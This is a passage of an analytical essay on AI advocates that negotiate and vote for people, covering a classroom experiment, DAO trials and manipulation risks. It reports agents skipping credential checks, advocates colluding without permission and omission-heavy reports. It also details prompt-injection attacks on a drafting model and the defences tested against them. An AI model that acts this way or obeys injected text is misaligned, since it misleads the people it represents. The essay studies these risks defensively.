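In class, each student trained an advocate by talking to it about how they would vote and why. The system saved the results in a file and placed the whole file in the advocate's prompt. The advocates ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that represented some employees in Project Deal.

The instructors had expected students to answer a series of yes-or-no questions, but several students found more inventive methods. After about twenty questions, one noticed that the advocate kept returning to subjects she had already covered, so she asked it for ten quick questions that she would find hard. It then asked about gun control and healthcare. Another student told the advocate to challenge his answers, which turned the interview into a debate.

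A third participant answered only five questions, but for each he set out the rule he wanted applied, the evidence to use and the exceptions. For example, his rule on emissions also covered deforestation, but not investment funds that screen companies on environmental and social grounds. A fourth asked the advocate what it had assumed about him. It replied that he wanted transparency and not restrictions, a principle he had never stated but agreed with. A fifth skipped the questions and had the model write a statement of her values from the newsletters she reads.

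On average, the advocates matched their students' votes 62 per cent of the time. The instructors compare this with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which is too easy a standard. Always giving the class's most common answer would score at least 50 per cent, and higher the more the students agreed with one another, so it might well have beaten the advocates. Nobody asked the students to vote a second time, so it also isn't clear how high a perfect advocate could have scored.

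Two advocates matched all ten votes. One belonged to the student who had asked for hard questions and the other to the student who had asked for a debate. The instructors think both methods are probably good ways to train advocates. They put the odds of getting two perfect scores by coin-flipping at about 1 in 4,600. For thirty advocates, the odds would be closer to 1 in 2,500. The instructors' figure would fit a group of about 22, so they may not have scored everyone.

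The advocates did better than coin-flipping on average, so a better comparison assumes that each had a 62 per cent chance of matching each vote. An advocate's chance of a perfect score would then be 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8 per cent, and the chance of at least two perfect scores among thirty would be about 3 per cent. This low probability suggests that some advocates really were more accurate than others.

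The training may not have made the difference, because some students are easier to predict, such as those who vote for anything that increases disclosure. Suppose an advocate matches half the students 75 per cent of the time and the other half 49 per cent of the time, however they train it. The average is still 62 per cent, but two or more perfect scores now turn up about one time in five. A question about gun control also seems unlikely to help an advocate vote on shareholder proposals. To find out whether the method matters, someone would have to assign students to methods at random and use many more than ten votes.

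On many issues, the students also didn't know what they thought, a problem that better interviews can't entirely solve. Sometimes the model suggested a principle that seemed right once they read it. At other times, the instructor writes, it felt as if they were letting Claude think for them. When a person has no settled view, a match between her vote and her advocate's may show only that the advocate persuaded her first.

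### A legislature with a hundred tokens each

The following week, the instructors put the same advocates into a simulated legislature. They picked the three shareholder proposals that had most divided the class and gave each advocate 100 tokens. The advocates could vote, make public statements and pay one another for votes. If an advocate accepted a payment, the program cast the promised vote even if the advocate later tried to vote differently. At each turn, an advocate received the history so far, the current vote count, the offers made to it, the deals in force and its balance.

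Students could watch the public proceedings on one screen and their own advocate's private log on another, but they could not intervene. The design therefore tested binding side deals, which most other systems forbid, and did not require ratification.

One student's advocate sold its vote on the proposal he cared about least, then spent the tokens on the two that mattered more to him. He finished with the most tokens in the class and thought the trade was what he would have wanted. The advocate had not been trained to trade across issues, and the instructors acknowledge that the trade may have been a fluke.

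Other students had worse results. One advocate voted against its student's views on all three proposals, failed to make any deals and gave no clear reason for any of this, even in its private log. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student wondered whether she had told it what she believed but not how strongly she believed it.

Many advocates also paid others that were already voting their way. In a vote that stands at 16 to 14, the losing side needs to flip two votes, and spending tokens on its own supporters doesn't help it do that. A binding deal with a supporter could still be useful, because it stops a rival from buying that vote later, but the instructors saw no sign that the advocates had worked this out or understood which votes were decisive.

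Part of the problem was that the tokens couldn't be spent outside the simulation, so they were worthless after the third proposal. An advocate that sold its last vote gave up something its student cared about for tokens it couldn't use. Real legislators who trade votes, by contrast, have careers and constituents to consider.

The training had also taught the advocates how each student would vote, but not what the student would trade away or refuse to compromise on. A tenant's advocate trained the same way might trade her vote on the lift for support on the bicycle shed without knowing whether she would accept that trade.

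This was a single run, and the instructors say they would need about twenty more, with the rules deliberately varied, to learn which of their choices had which effects. An earlier experiment by one of the instructors suggests that longer runs may bring other problems. In it, Claude agents with invented goals had to divide a fixed pool of tokens and could write their own constitution. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under 200 words to almost 10,000, and the agents were spending nearly all their debates on procedure.

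### Advocates with real money and real votes

A few organisations have let advocates take part in decisions with real stakes, and most of what is known about these trials comes from their operators. Simocracy is the closest to the full design of negotiation, report and ratification. According to its slides, *What came next* (2026), each person spends about five minutes writing a "constitution" of their values, priorities and red lines. Their advocate, called a "sim", then deliberates with the others on a grant round or a community budget and reports back, and the person confirms the decision.

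To divide money, each sim draws a curve for every proposal, showing how much good each extra pound would do. A program then hands out the budget in small steps, each time to the proposal where the next step is worth most. Suppose a tenant's sim values the first £1,000 for better lighting at 10 points, the second £1,000 at 4, and the first £1,000 for a bicycle rack at 6. On her curves alone, a £2,000 budget would be split equally between the two. The curves show how quickly the benefit of extra money falls for each project, which a single preferred split of the budget does not. But five minutes of writing can't supply all those numbers, so the sim has to make most of them up.

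In one example, seven sims divided $5,000 among eight proposals. The slides do not report whether the seven people thought the division was right. Simocracy also makes each sim a public record and publishes its reasoning, so anyone can check the result, but this would not suit a tenant who wants to hide that she is short of money. Frontier Tower's *Human Flourishing Floor Governance Experiment* announces a trial of several months in which people on one floor of a San Francisco building would use Simocracy to help allocate a shared budget.

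The largest documented case comes from Arbitrum, a blockchain network run partly by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose members vote on its rules and spending. Members vote in proportion to their holdings of a digital token called ARB, so those with small holdings have little reason to vote. In September 2024, the DAO lent the votes of 7 million ARB from its treasury to a pool run by Event Horizon, where ordinary members could decide together how to use them. In the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates*, a critic points out that Event Horizon had once estimated it could attract over 2,600 voters. During the first six months, between 10 and 15 people took part in a typical vote.

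In spring 2025, Event Horizon switched to advocates, which it calls "consuls". A member spends less than two minutes answering a few questions. The consul then reads each proposal and the forum discussion about it, and votes on the member's behalf until the member tells it to stop. Members can see in advance how their consul will vote, read its reasons and instruct it to vote differently. The consuls do not bargain with one another. Event Horizon reports that the number of voters per proposal rose from about 10 to 150 within two weeks.

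This shows that people will set up an advocate when they won't attend to the decisions themselves, but not that the advocate represents them well. A consul keeps voting even if its owner stops paying attention, so turnout now measures how many people once answered a few questions. Event Horizon proposes to judge accuracy partly by whether people keep using their consuls, which has the same weakness as counting revisions on Habermolt.

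Event Horizon argues that 1,000 consuls with 95 per cent accuracy would be clearly better than 10 people voting for themselves. The argument has some merit, since ten volunteers are a poor sample of a large membership, and in the Brazilian study predictions for absent people improved estimates of what the group wanted. But the 95 per cent is hypothetical. The Stanford students put far more effort into their advocates and got 62 per cent, although on different questions. If the consuls tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them won't cancel those mistakes out.

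Other members of the DAO objected mainly that nobody had approved the change. The DAO had lent its votes to get more people involved, and L2BEAT, a member that had supported the original plan, proposed that the DAO now vote on the switch and on how much power the consuls should have. In the thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, one participant complained that it was unclear how the agents made decisions, what values guided them or where to find their voting record, but added that the pool had done the DAO no harm. Event Horizon had already offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it, which would have left the consuls voting only when they made no difference.

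Event Horizon supported L2BEAT's proposal. The most popular option cut the loan to 100,000 ARB, and the same thread records the start of the transfer of the other 6.9 million back to the treasury. Split among 150 consuls, the smaller loan gave each about 670 ARB's worth of votes, down from the 43,000 that Event Horizon had reported. The pool kept voting, and Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV Council Compensation Calibration* (2025) shows 229 votes for a proposal that October, 123 against and 32 abstentions.

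## How the process can be manipulated

An advocate that refuses any rent rise above 2 per cent may get its principal a better deal than her neighbours think fair, but it has not manipulated anyone, because the others know its position and can say no. One way to tell hard bargaining from manipulation is to ask whether a tactic still works once everybody knows about it. Refusing to give way still works, and in the theory of strategic delegation it works only if the other side knows about it. Registering the same person four times or leaving a concession out of a report stops working once people find out.

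Exaggeration is a borderline case. Low and Duys count pushing an advocate towards a more extreme position as a way of gaming their platform, and doing so does depend on hiding one's real view. But people have always asked for more than they expect to get, and nobody can check how much a tenant minds the stairs. A group probably has to deal with exaggeration through its choice of voting rule and prohibit only what it can check, such as false identities. An advocate would also break the rules if it falsely told the others that the landlord had already settled for 3 per cent.

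### Leading the interview

Whoever writes the interviewer's instructions, perhaps the platform or a landlord who pays for the service, can influence the opinion it records. An interview that opens by asking a tenant on the fifth floor how she gets her shopping upstairs will probably record that she wants a lift. If it opens by asking what she would give up to pay more rent, it may record that she opposes a rent rise. She could be answering honestly both times. Low and Duys point out that the advocate also chooses what to save in its memory and how to interpret vague answers.

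The nine households in the working group ranked three texts: A (the lift now), B (the insulation first) and C (no rise and no work). Four households ranked them A, B, C. If questions about cost led two of those four to switch to C, A, B, C would win. If only one switched, the result would be a three-way tie.

Low and Duys did not measure how far framing moves people, but research on AI interviewers offers some indirect evidence. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated the interviewer's impartiality above the midpoint of the scale. They liked both the text and voice versions, but the two produced different styles of response and so qualitatively different data. Someone who takes only one version can't know what she would have said in the other, so her sense of being treated fairly is a poor safeguard against framing.

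*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) describes a chatbot instructed to ask open, non-leading questions and avoid suggesting answers. This rule is sensible but has not been tested as a defence. AI interviewers can also shuffle the order of questions and answer options, according to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), so order effects should roughly cancel out in a large group. If tenants who heard about the cost first wanted much less than tenants who heard about the stairs first, the committee would also know that the interview was shaping the answers.

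Shuffling the order of the interview questions does little for an individual tenant, because her advocate negotiates from a single interview, in whichever order she got. She would need a second interview with the questions in reverse order, and her advocate would have to ask her about any answer that changed.

### One person, several advocates

Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could send several agents into a deliberation on Habermolt, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Suppose one of the two households that put C first enters three more advocates under invented names, all ranking the texts C, A, B. Of the twelve advocates, four now rank the texts A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and five rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 9 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 5, and C beats A by 8 to 4. The majorities still form a cycle, but the narrowest is now B's over C instead of C's over A.

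| From | To | Strongest path | Votes at each link | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A to B | 9 | 9 |
| B | A | B to C to A | 7, 8 | 7 |
| A | C | A to B to C | 9, 7 | 7 |
| C | A | C to A | 8 | 8 |
| B | C | B to C | 7 | 7 |
| C | B | C to A to B | 8, 9 | 8 |

C now beats both A and B by 8 to 7, so it replaces A as the winner and the lift stays broken. With only two extra advocates, A and C would have tied. The Schulze method's independence of clones does not prevent this, because it protects against near copies of a text, not of a voter.

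A group can make duplicates less useful by requiring more than a simple majority to change the status quo. Suppose up to three of the twelve advocates may be duplicates. That leaves nine real voters, so a change needs eight votes to guarantee the support of five of them, a majority. If four may be duplicates, it needs nine votes, one more than the eight real voters can supply. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes a general result by Shahaf and colleagues: real voters are guaranteed the ability to change the status quo only until a third of the electorate is fake. In the tenants' case, the rule would have helped the cheat, whose duplicates voted for the status quo.

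Keeping duplicates out is better, and a tenants' committee can do that easily because it has a list of flats and can give each household one code. An open platform has no such list. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts Douceur's finding that, unless a central authority vouches for identities, nobody can prevent duplicates except under unrealistic assumptions. Some systems instead look for clusters of accounts with few links to trusted ones. Others assign low trust to every newcomer, which puts honest ones at a disadvantage.

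Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a real person who holds no other such credential. The crypto project World, which Sam Altman co-founded, has extended its version to AI agents. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, a verified person can delegate the credential to an agent, which can then prove that it represents a unique human without revealing who.

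The most secure form of the credential requires an iris scan on a special device, as eWeek's *Sam Altman-Backed Startup Aims to Verify Humans Behind AI Transactions* explains. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* adds that users also need World's app and a supported agent. If this credential were required, people who can't reach a scanner or don't want a company to scan their eyes would lose their advocates. Some of them, such as a retired woman who can't get downstairs to a meeting, are the people advocates were supposed to bring in. Even with the requirement, a landlord could pay ten people to lend him their credentials.

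One verified person can run any number of agents, so the system has to count people, not agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that checks designed to give each person one account do not carry over directly to agents, because an agent's "uniqueness" depends on things like its model and its operator. It also describes an experiment in which language-model agents assigned to verify one another's credentials occasionally agreed to skip the check. Ordinary software should therefore do the checking. According to a draft submitted to the IETF (2026), the body that develops many internet standards, records of what agents do currently lead back to a key or an account, and no standard element shows that a verified person controls that key or account.

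### Taking over the drafting model

A participant with one vote can try to control the model that writes the group's text. Prompt injection helped one agent claim more value than any other in the negotiation competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. Gudiño-Rosero later tested it in group decisions, in a chapter of the 2026 thesis that also covers the Brazilian volunteers and the Swiss lawmakers. The thesis is mainly about digital twins, but these attacks target an AI mediator.

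The material came from the 2023 sessions of the Habermas Machine, in which groups wrote opinions on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. For 62 questions, Gudiño-Rosero replaced one person's opinion with an attack and used seven fairly small models to write consensus statements from the whole set. A classifier then labelled each statement as agreeing with the proposal, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The analysis covered only cases in which the model had reported the majority's view correctly before the attack, which left 35,521 pairs of statements to compare.

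| Statement before the attack | Attacker wanted | Statements that moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Agreement | 79.2% |
| Disagreeing | Agreement | 58% |
| Ambiguous | Disagreement | 49.2% |
| Agreeing | Disagreement | 35.3% |

One hostile text among about five opinions was often enough to reverse the result. Groups without a clear majority were the most vulnerable, and they are also where a neutral draft matters most. Direct orders to the model and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. This suggests that the models were treating a participant's text as an instruction more than they were being persuaded by it. On almost every model, attacks succeeded more often when they favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing pro-independence parties.

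Gudiño-Rosero tested defences on one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. With no defence, the verdict changed in 57.9 per cent of cases. Adding a second model that detected and deleted attacks reduced this to 47.7 per cent. Converting each remaining opinion into a stance with a few bullet points reduced it to 41.6 per cent. Training the drafting model to list everyone's stance and work out the majority before writing helped most, reducing it to 20.2 per cent. However, the full defence also changed the verdict in about 15 per cent of cases where nobody had attacked.

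The detector caught more than 99 per cent of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, yet the error rate fell by only about ten points. Most of the remaining errors can't have come from the attacks, because the drafting model never saw those attacks. A small model may miscount a divided group when one of the opinions is missing. If so, the 57.9 per cent figure overstates the damage from the attacks, and much of the benefit of training came from better counting. But the attacks clearly did some damage, since ambiguous statements tended to move in the direction the attacker wanted.

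A committee can avoid part of this problem by leaving the counting to an ordinary program. An injected message can't change how software adds up nine rankings, although it might still change the rankings the advocates submit. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that attackers can study any published detector and write attacks that evade it. The experiment used only attacks that a person could read, so it doesn't show how well the defences would work against strings of characters that look like gibberish but still affect a model.

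Advocates that exchange messages directly are probably more vulnerable to attack than a mediator. With one message, an attacker could ask thirty-nine of them for the secrets of the people they represent, as well as for their votes. Gudiño-Rosero suggests drafting statements in small local groups and then combining them, which would confine an attack to one group at first. This resembles the virtual tables that Tessler and colleagues proposed, and neither scheme has been tested.

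A separate program could also store the tenant's limit of 4 per cent and show her advocate only whether an offer is acceptable. A rival could still discover the limit by offering 3 per cent, then 4, then 5, so the program would have to restrict the number of tries.

### Collusion and the shared supplier

Identity checks don't stop collusion, because everyone involved may be a real person with one advocate. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) lists extensive economic research on both false names and collusion, much of it from before language models. Advocates make collusion easier. Without them, the three lower-floor households that could defeat text A by moving C to the top would have to meet and work out a plan themselves, but their advocates could find one and carry it out in seconds.

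An alliance that everyone knows about is ordinary politics. It becomes collusion when the allies hide it from the rest of the group. It is worse if the advocates arrange it without permission from the people they represent.

Choosing a rule that resists collusion can help, but it does not protect against duplicate advocates. Suppose nine tenants are voting only on the size of the rent rise, and the median of their preferred figures will be adopted. Those figures are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8 per cent, so the median is 4. The four tenants who want less cannot reduce it by all claiming to want zero. But if everyone reports their true preference and one of those four enters three duplicate advocates that each ask for zero, the median falls to 2.5.

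Even if everyone has equal access to the model, the company that supplies it may have more influence than any group of tenants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that when both sides of a dispute rely on the most capable AI, its suppliers could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Suppose 24 of the 40 households support a proposal and 16 oppose it. If the shared model makes each supporter's advocate vote the wrong way one time in five, but never does this to an opponent's advocate, the proposal loses its majority about 74 per cent of the time. With the same error rate on both sides, it loses its majority about 23 per cent of the time.

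The supplier need not intend any of this. The GPT judge that Low and colleagues used was sensitive to which company's model had written a statement. Advocates that rank one another's drafts could have the same sensitivity, which might favour one company's customers.

Using several suppliers would make it harder for one company to control the result. But any bias their models share might remain, and some tenants would have stronger advocates than others.

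### Slanting the report

A platform that advertises how many of its deals people accept has a reason to make every deal look good. Instead of a full account, the woman on the fifth floor might receive this:

> Your first choice won. The landlord will replace the lift now, and the rent will go up by 4 per cent, which is within the amount you said you could manage. Six of the nine households preferred this to starting with the insulation.

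All of it is true, but it leaves out the promise her advocate gave up, the possible second rise and the five households that preferred no rise. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) distinguishes summaries that leave some people out from summaries that misstate what they said. A tenant could find a misstatement by checking one sentence against the record, but she would have to read the whole record to find an omission.

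AI summaries leave things out even when nobody intends it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summaries of public opinion. In one part of the study, the models summarised 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. A separate model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who thought their views differed from most Americans' scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

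The models also represented opinions with unusual content less well, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. These gaps are small, but the gap for randomly chosen opinions was only 0.001 to 0.002. The scoring model is imprecise, since its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's. The two minorities barely overlapped, so a check designed to protect one would mostly miss the other. A platform accused of deliberately burying an objection could also plausibly blame the model's unintended bias.

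An advocate could also argue for the deal, particularly if the tenant can ask it questions. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 text conversations among 6,923 people. In three of them, AI systems and human persuaders argued for set positions on UK policy. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved people 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. Of the people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

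In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information it gives. AI averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether they felt the other side had made things up.

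None of these experiments tested advocates. The persuaders were strangers, and nobody had to decide whether to accept a deal about their own rent. A tenant might be harder to persuade when her money is at stake, or easier to persuade because she trusts her own advocate more than a stranger. Her advocate also knows a lot about her, but the evidence on whether that would make it more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to people's psychology were clearly more persuasive and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

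Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again after five to ten months, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political opinions but not about ratification, because if a tenant has until Sunday to answer, the persuasion has to last only a few days.

The defence with the most evidence is a strict word limit on the report and any follow-up conversation, though that evidence comes from a different setting. But a shorter report has to leave more out, so the committee could require every report to list the advocate's concessions and all the vote counts. Beth Simone Noveck, in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, argues that when AI condenses what the public tells a government, people should be able to trace the result back to the evidence and contest it. In the tenant's case, each sentence of the report could link to the messages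 behind it, which would help her check what the report includes but not what it omits.

### Which attacks leave traces

The tenant's chances of discovering an attack depend on whose records she can see. She has her own interview and report, and perhaps her advocate's messages, but many attacks show up only when records from different households are compared.

| Attack | What the tenant could find | What someone with all the records could find |
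|---|---|---|
| Leading interview | Her transcript, in which the questions may look normal | Answers that vary with the order of the questions |
| Duplicate advocates | Nothing, unless the list of voters is public | More advocates than households, or several with nearly the same messages |
| Prompt injection | The hostile text, if she can read the messages | A draft that changes sharply after one message |
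| Collusion | Little beyond a surprising result | Rankings that contradict what several principals said in their interviews |
| Supplier influence | Nothing | A different result when the same instructions run on another company's model |
| Slanted report | A missing concession, if she reads the log | Reports that keep omitting the same kind of fact |

Publishing all the records, as Simocracy does, would expose the secrets that people gave their advocates. A committee could instead let an outside auditor read the full logs of a few households chosen at random. If the platform had slanted ten of the forty reports, an auditor who checked eight at random would find at least one of them about 92 per cent of the time. The auditor would have to read the 12,000 words of negotiation and compare each of the eight reports with them, which is perhaps a day's work. The tenants would also have to find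 an auditor whom neither the landlord nor the platform had chosen.

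## Legitimacy, accountability and rules for delegated negotiation

Even if the auditor finds that nobody cheated and that every advocate predicted its household's preferences correctly, a tenant facing a 4 per cent rise could still object that she never gave anyone permission to agree to it. Similarly, a supermarket that correctly predicts a customer will buy milk tomorrow can't charge her card today. Low and Duys accept that predicting a person's preferences correctly does not give an advocate a mandate to act on them.

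### Following instructions or using judgment

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin held that formal representation has two parts, permission and accountability, the means by which people can make a representative answer for what it does. A tenant gives permission when she sets up her advocate, and she holds it to account when she corrects it or rejects a deal. But her permission means little unless she knows how much she is allowing the advocate to do. Letting it speak for her at a meeting is a much smaller step than letting it commit her to paying another £30 a month.

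Representatives who have permission can act as delegates, who follow the instructions of the people they represent, or as trustees, who do what they themselves think best. The classic defence of trustees is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave in November 1774, just after the city had elected him to Parliament. His fellow member favoured binding instructions from voters. Burke disagreed and told the voters, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he also denied that a member of Parliament should act "as an agent and advocate, against other agents and advocates", a description that fits forty AI advocates bargaining over rent.

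Burke's practical objection to binding instructions was that they separate the people who hear the arguments from the people who decide. Voters in Bristol would decide a question before the debate began, perhaps 300 miles away. Delegated negotiation has a similar gap, because the advocates exchange 12,000 words and the tenant decides from a one-page report.

Burke wanted representatives to decide for themselves, but his voters could remove him, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest in Bristol when he was clearly going to lose. An AI advocate faces no election, and its supplier may never notice one unhappy tenant. This is a good reason to keep advocates closer to their instructions than Burke would have liked. If an advocate comes across a strong new argument, it can tell the person it represents instead of acting on it. For example, if a surveyor reports that the lift cables won't last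 the winter, the ground-floor tenant should hear that before his advocate gives up his opposition.

Often the principal has no view for their advocate to follow. Suppose the committee also has to choose between two lift contractors. Ten households have an opinion, and they prefer the first contractor by 6 to 4. The other thirty have never heard of either. If their advocates guess, and the model they share is biased towards the second contractor, 21 of the thirty might choose it. The second contractor then wins by 25 to 15 because of the model's bias. If the thirty abstain, the first contractor wins with the support of only six of the forty households.

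Abstaining seems better, because those six households at least have an opinion. The committee could also require a minimum number of real opinions before a vote counts. Both require an advocate to recognise when it is guessing, which Low and Duys consider half of the solution to people never checking their advocates. The other half is making the decisions important enough that people want to check.

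A person can have no opinion about contractors and still have a stake in the choice. The woman on the fifth floor still can't afford a rise of more than 4 per cent, so her advocate can oppose a contractor whose price would push the rise above that limit and otherwise stay out of the choice.

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that, as models improve, an advocate could vote as its principal would if she had the time and knowledge to study the question. They call their AI representatives delegates, but an advocate that did this would be a trustee. Its votes would also be very hard to check, because if the tenant disagreed with one, the supplier could always reply that she hadn't studied the matter. They recommend research on showing people the conclusions predicted for them and letting them decide whether they agree. The prediction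 would then serve as advice, which is probably the safest use for it.

### What people lose by staying at home

People also learn from arguing with one another. Sajjanhar (2026), in *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India's Digital Infrastructure*, argues that people test claims and come to understand one another through negotiation, disagreement and compromise, so software that takes over these tasks removes some of that learning along with the inconvenience. Low and Duys agree that much of the value of deliberation comes from the process, and that people who always send an agent might lose the skill.

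Waves, a €1 million trial of digital democracy in two English council areas, offers some evidence about what human contact adds. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the trial's early stages in Camden, a London borough. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. The organisers then picked a random sample of 41 of them that reflected the borough's population for three online discussions.

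For part of the time, the participants could hear but not see each other. Several said they would have preferred video, and the organiser who wrote the account thought that starting with cameras on had been crucial to building relationships. Some small groups had no human facilitator, only software that nudged people who hadn't spoken. Some of these groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Depending on the session, between 83 and 93 per cent of participants felt they had opportunities to share their ideas, but several found even 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long.

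These are one organiser's reflections partway through a trial that had no comparison group and no advocates, so they can't establish that meeting other people changed anyone's mind or made anyone a better citizen. They suggest that a good discussion is easy to damage. The organiser noticed a loss when only the faces or the facilitator was missing, and advocates would remove the whole conversation. But one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word", apparently because they were nervous, and people like them might say more to an advocate.

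Low and Duys reply that advocates are for people who would otherwise be absent. Waves supports this reply. More than 1,150 of the residents who answered the first question did not join the discussions, so an advocate would not have replaced a discussion they took part in.

The reply is weaker if people stop attending because they can send advocates. Suppose 12 of the 40 households usually come to meetings. Advocates could bring in the other 28, but if eight of the 12 send advocates too, only four households still talk face to face. No trial has measured how often this would happen. The committee could discourage it by holding its meeting first and then letting advocates respond for those who couldn't come.

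AI can also help people practise winning support for a policy. *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which users write a policy and try to persuade 90 AI personas, each modelled on a real US worker who gave a voice interview. A language model predicts how strongly each worker would support the policy, and users can click on a persona to hear clips of that worker explaining their experiences and views. The predictions and clips change when the user revises the policy. In a test, the predictions matched positions the workers had stated beforehand 82 per cent of the time. An 18 per cent error rate would be serious in a vote but matters less in an exercise.

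In a randomised experiment, 44 US university students used Agora to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether firms should hire domestic applicants first. Some used the full version, which included the voices and stories, and the rest used a control version that showed only how support was distributed. Students with the full version rated their understanding of others more highly (5.60 against 4.72). They also acknowledged other perspectives more in their statements, scoring 0.59 against 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale.

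Both groups ended with predicted support of about 70 to 75 per cent. Some students in the control group reached that level by making their policies vaguer, and one admitted to making the wording convoluted. An advocate that a company trained to win acceptance might also learn to make proposals vague or convoluted.

Agora's experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that hearing people's reasons helps students take account of them during the exercise. Four of the five questionnaire measures showed no statistically significant difference, and the experiment didn't test whether students were better at settling a real dispute a month later. Because both groups used the tool, it can't establish how the tool compares with talking to people. But it suggests a better kind of report for the tenant. If her neighbours had agreed to let her, she could change a term in the draft deal, see which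 households would probably object, and hear why.

### Who controls the advocate

A tenant may get a free advocate from a property website that earns its money from landlords. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn about such arrangements in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They contrast "platform agents", which serve the companies that run them, with "agent advocates", which serve and answer to their users. They use "agent advocates" to cover agents for shopping and browsing as well as negotiation. They expect platform agents to be the default, because large platforms already have the users, data and money.

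A platform agent could come to know its user as well as a close friend does and use that knowledge to steer her. She would also find it hard to leave, because a rival would have to learn everything about her from scratch. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) adds that small biases accumulate over a long task even when each step seems to help the user. If an advocate makes ten concessions, and each needlessly gives away an extra 2 per cent of what its principal has left, she ends up with about 82 per cent of what she could have kept, though no single concession would look suspicious in a log.

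Kapoor and colleagues want governments to support open models and affordable computing power, so that small companies can build advocates without depending on a platform. They also want common technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from blocking outside agents. Each agent would carry credentials showing what it can do and who answers for its actions. Independent clearing houses would check transactions for collusion and prompt injection, and give people a way to seek redress.

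Users could also tell their agents to negotiate only with equally capable agents. This might work in a market, where a buyer can go elsewhere, but a tenant can't choose different neighbours, so a building's committee would have to give everyone the same model.

A larger difference between markets and group decisions is that a group still needs someone to run the negotiation. Kapoor and colleagues hope that loyal agents will let two parties cut out a self-interested intermediary, but whoever runs a negotiation among forty tenants chooses the speaking order, the drafting model and the voting rule. Each tenant could have a perfectly loyal advocate and still lose out because the platform chose rules that favoured the landlord. The committee therefore needs control over the rules of the negotiation as well as the advocates.

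Running an advocate on the tenant's own device would keep her secrets from the supplier. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent* presents this as technically realistic, but in 2025 Kapoor and colleagues expected it to remain infeasible for some time. Running advocates on personal devices could also make the bargaining less equal, because a model small enough for a cheap phone would probably negotiate worse than one in a data centre, much as Haiku got Anthropic's employees worse prices than Opus did. The tenant's control over the device also wouldn't guarantee that the advocate is loyal to her. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody has solved how to make agents reliably loyal, and that a company that starts out serving users may later change its mind.

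A public advocate would avoid some of these commercial conflicts. Sajjanhar's article describes Doot, a proposal to give every Indian citizen their own agent. Doot would build on public systems such as Aadhaar, for biometric identity, and UPI, for payments. Ramesh Raskar of MIT gave the example of a 70-year-old woman in rural Bihar who wants to attend the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. Her agent would arrange her travel, food and lodging, provided the vendors had agents too.

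Sajjanhar objects that owning an agent gives the woman no power over the identity systems, data standards and training data that determine what it can do for her. She also points out that a proxy acts on the answers it invents, whereas an assistant's invented answers are only a nuisance. Ratification is a reasonable defence against invented answers in large decisions, but people don't want to approve every small purchase, such as a train ticket.

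Sajjanhar's first objection is harder to answer, especially when the state is the other party. A council tenant would have good reason to worry if the council that set her rent also ran her advocate. Public defenders face a similar conflict, since the state pays both them and the prosecutors. A partial remedy is for the state to fund an independent body that employs the defenders, and a public advocate service could work the same way.

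Whoever supplies the advocates, people will need ways to check them. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, has a programme called Scaling Trust. In the programme's thesis, Obadia (2026) imagines a society in which many agents hold people's private information, and negotiate and verify things for them at low cost. This is still a research goal. Technical checks could be very useful for proving, for example, that the approved version of an advocate ran and never offered more than 4 per cent, but they could not prove that the interview had recorded what the tenant really wanted.

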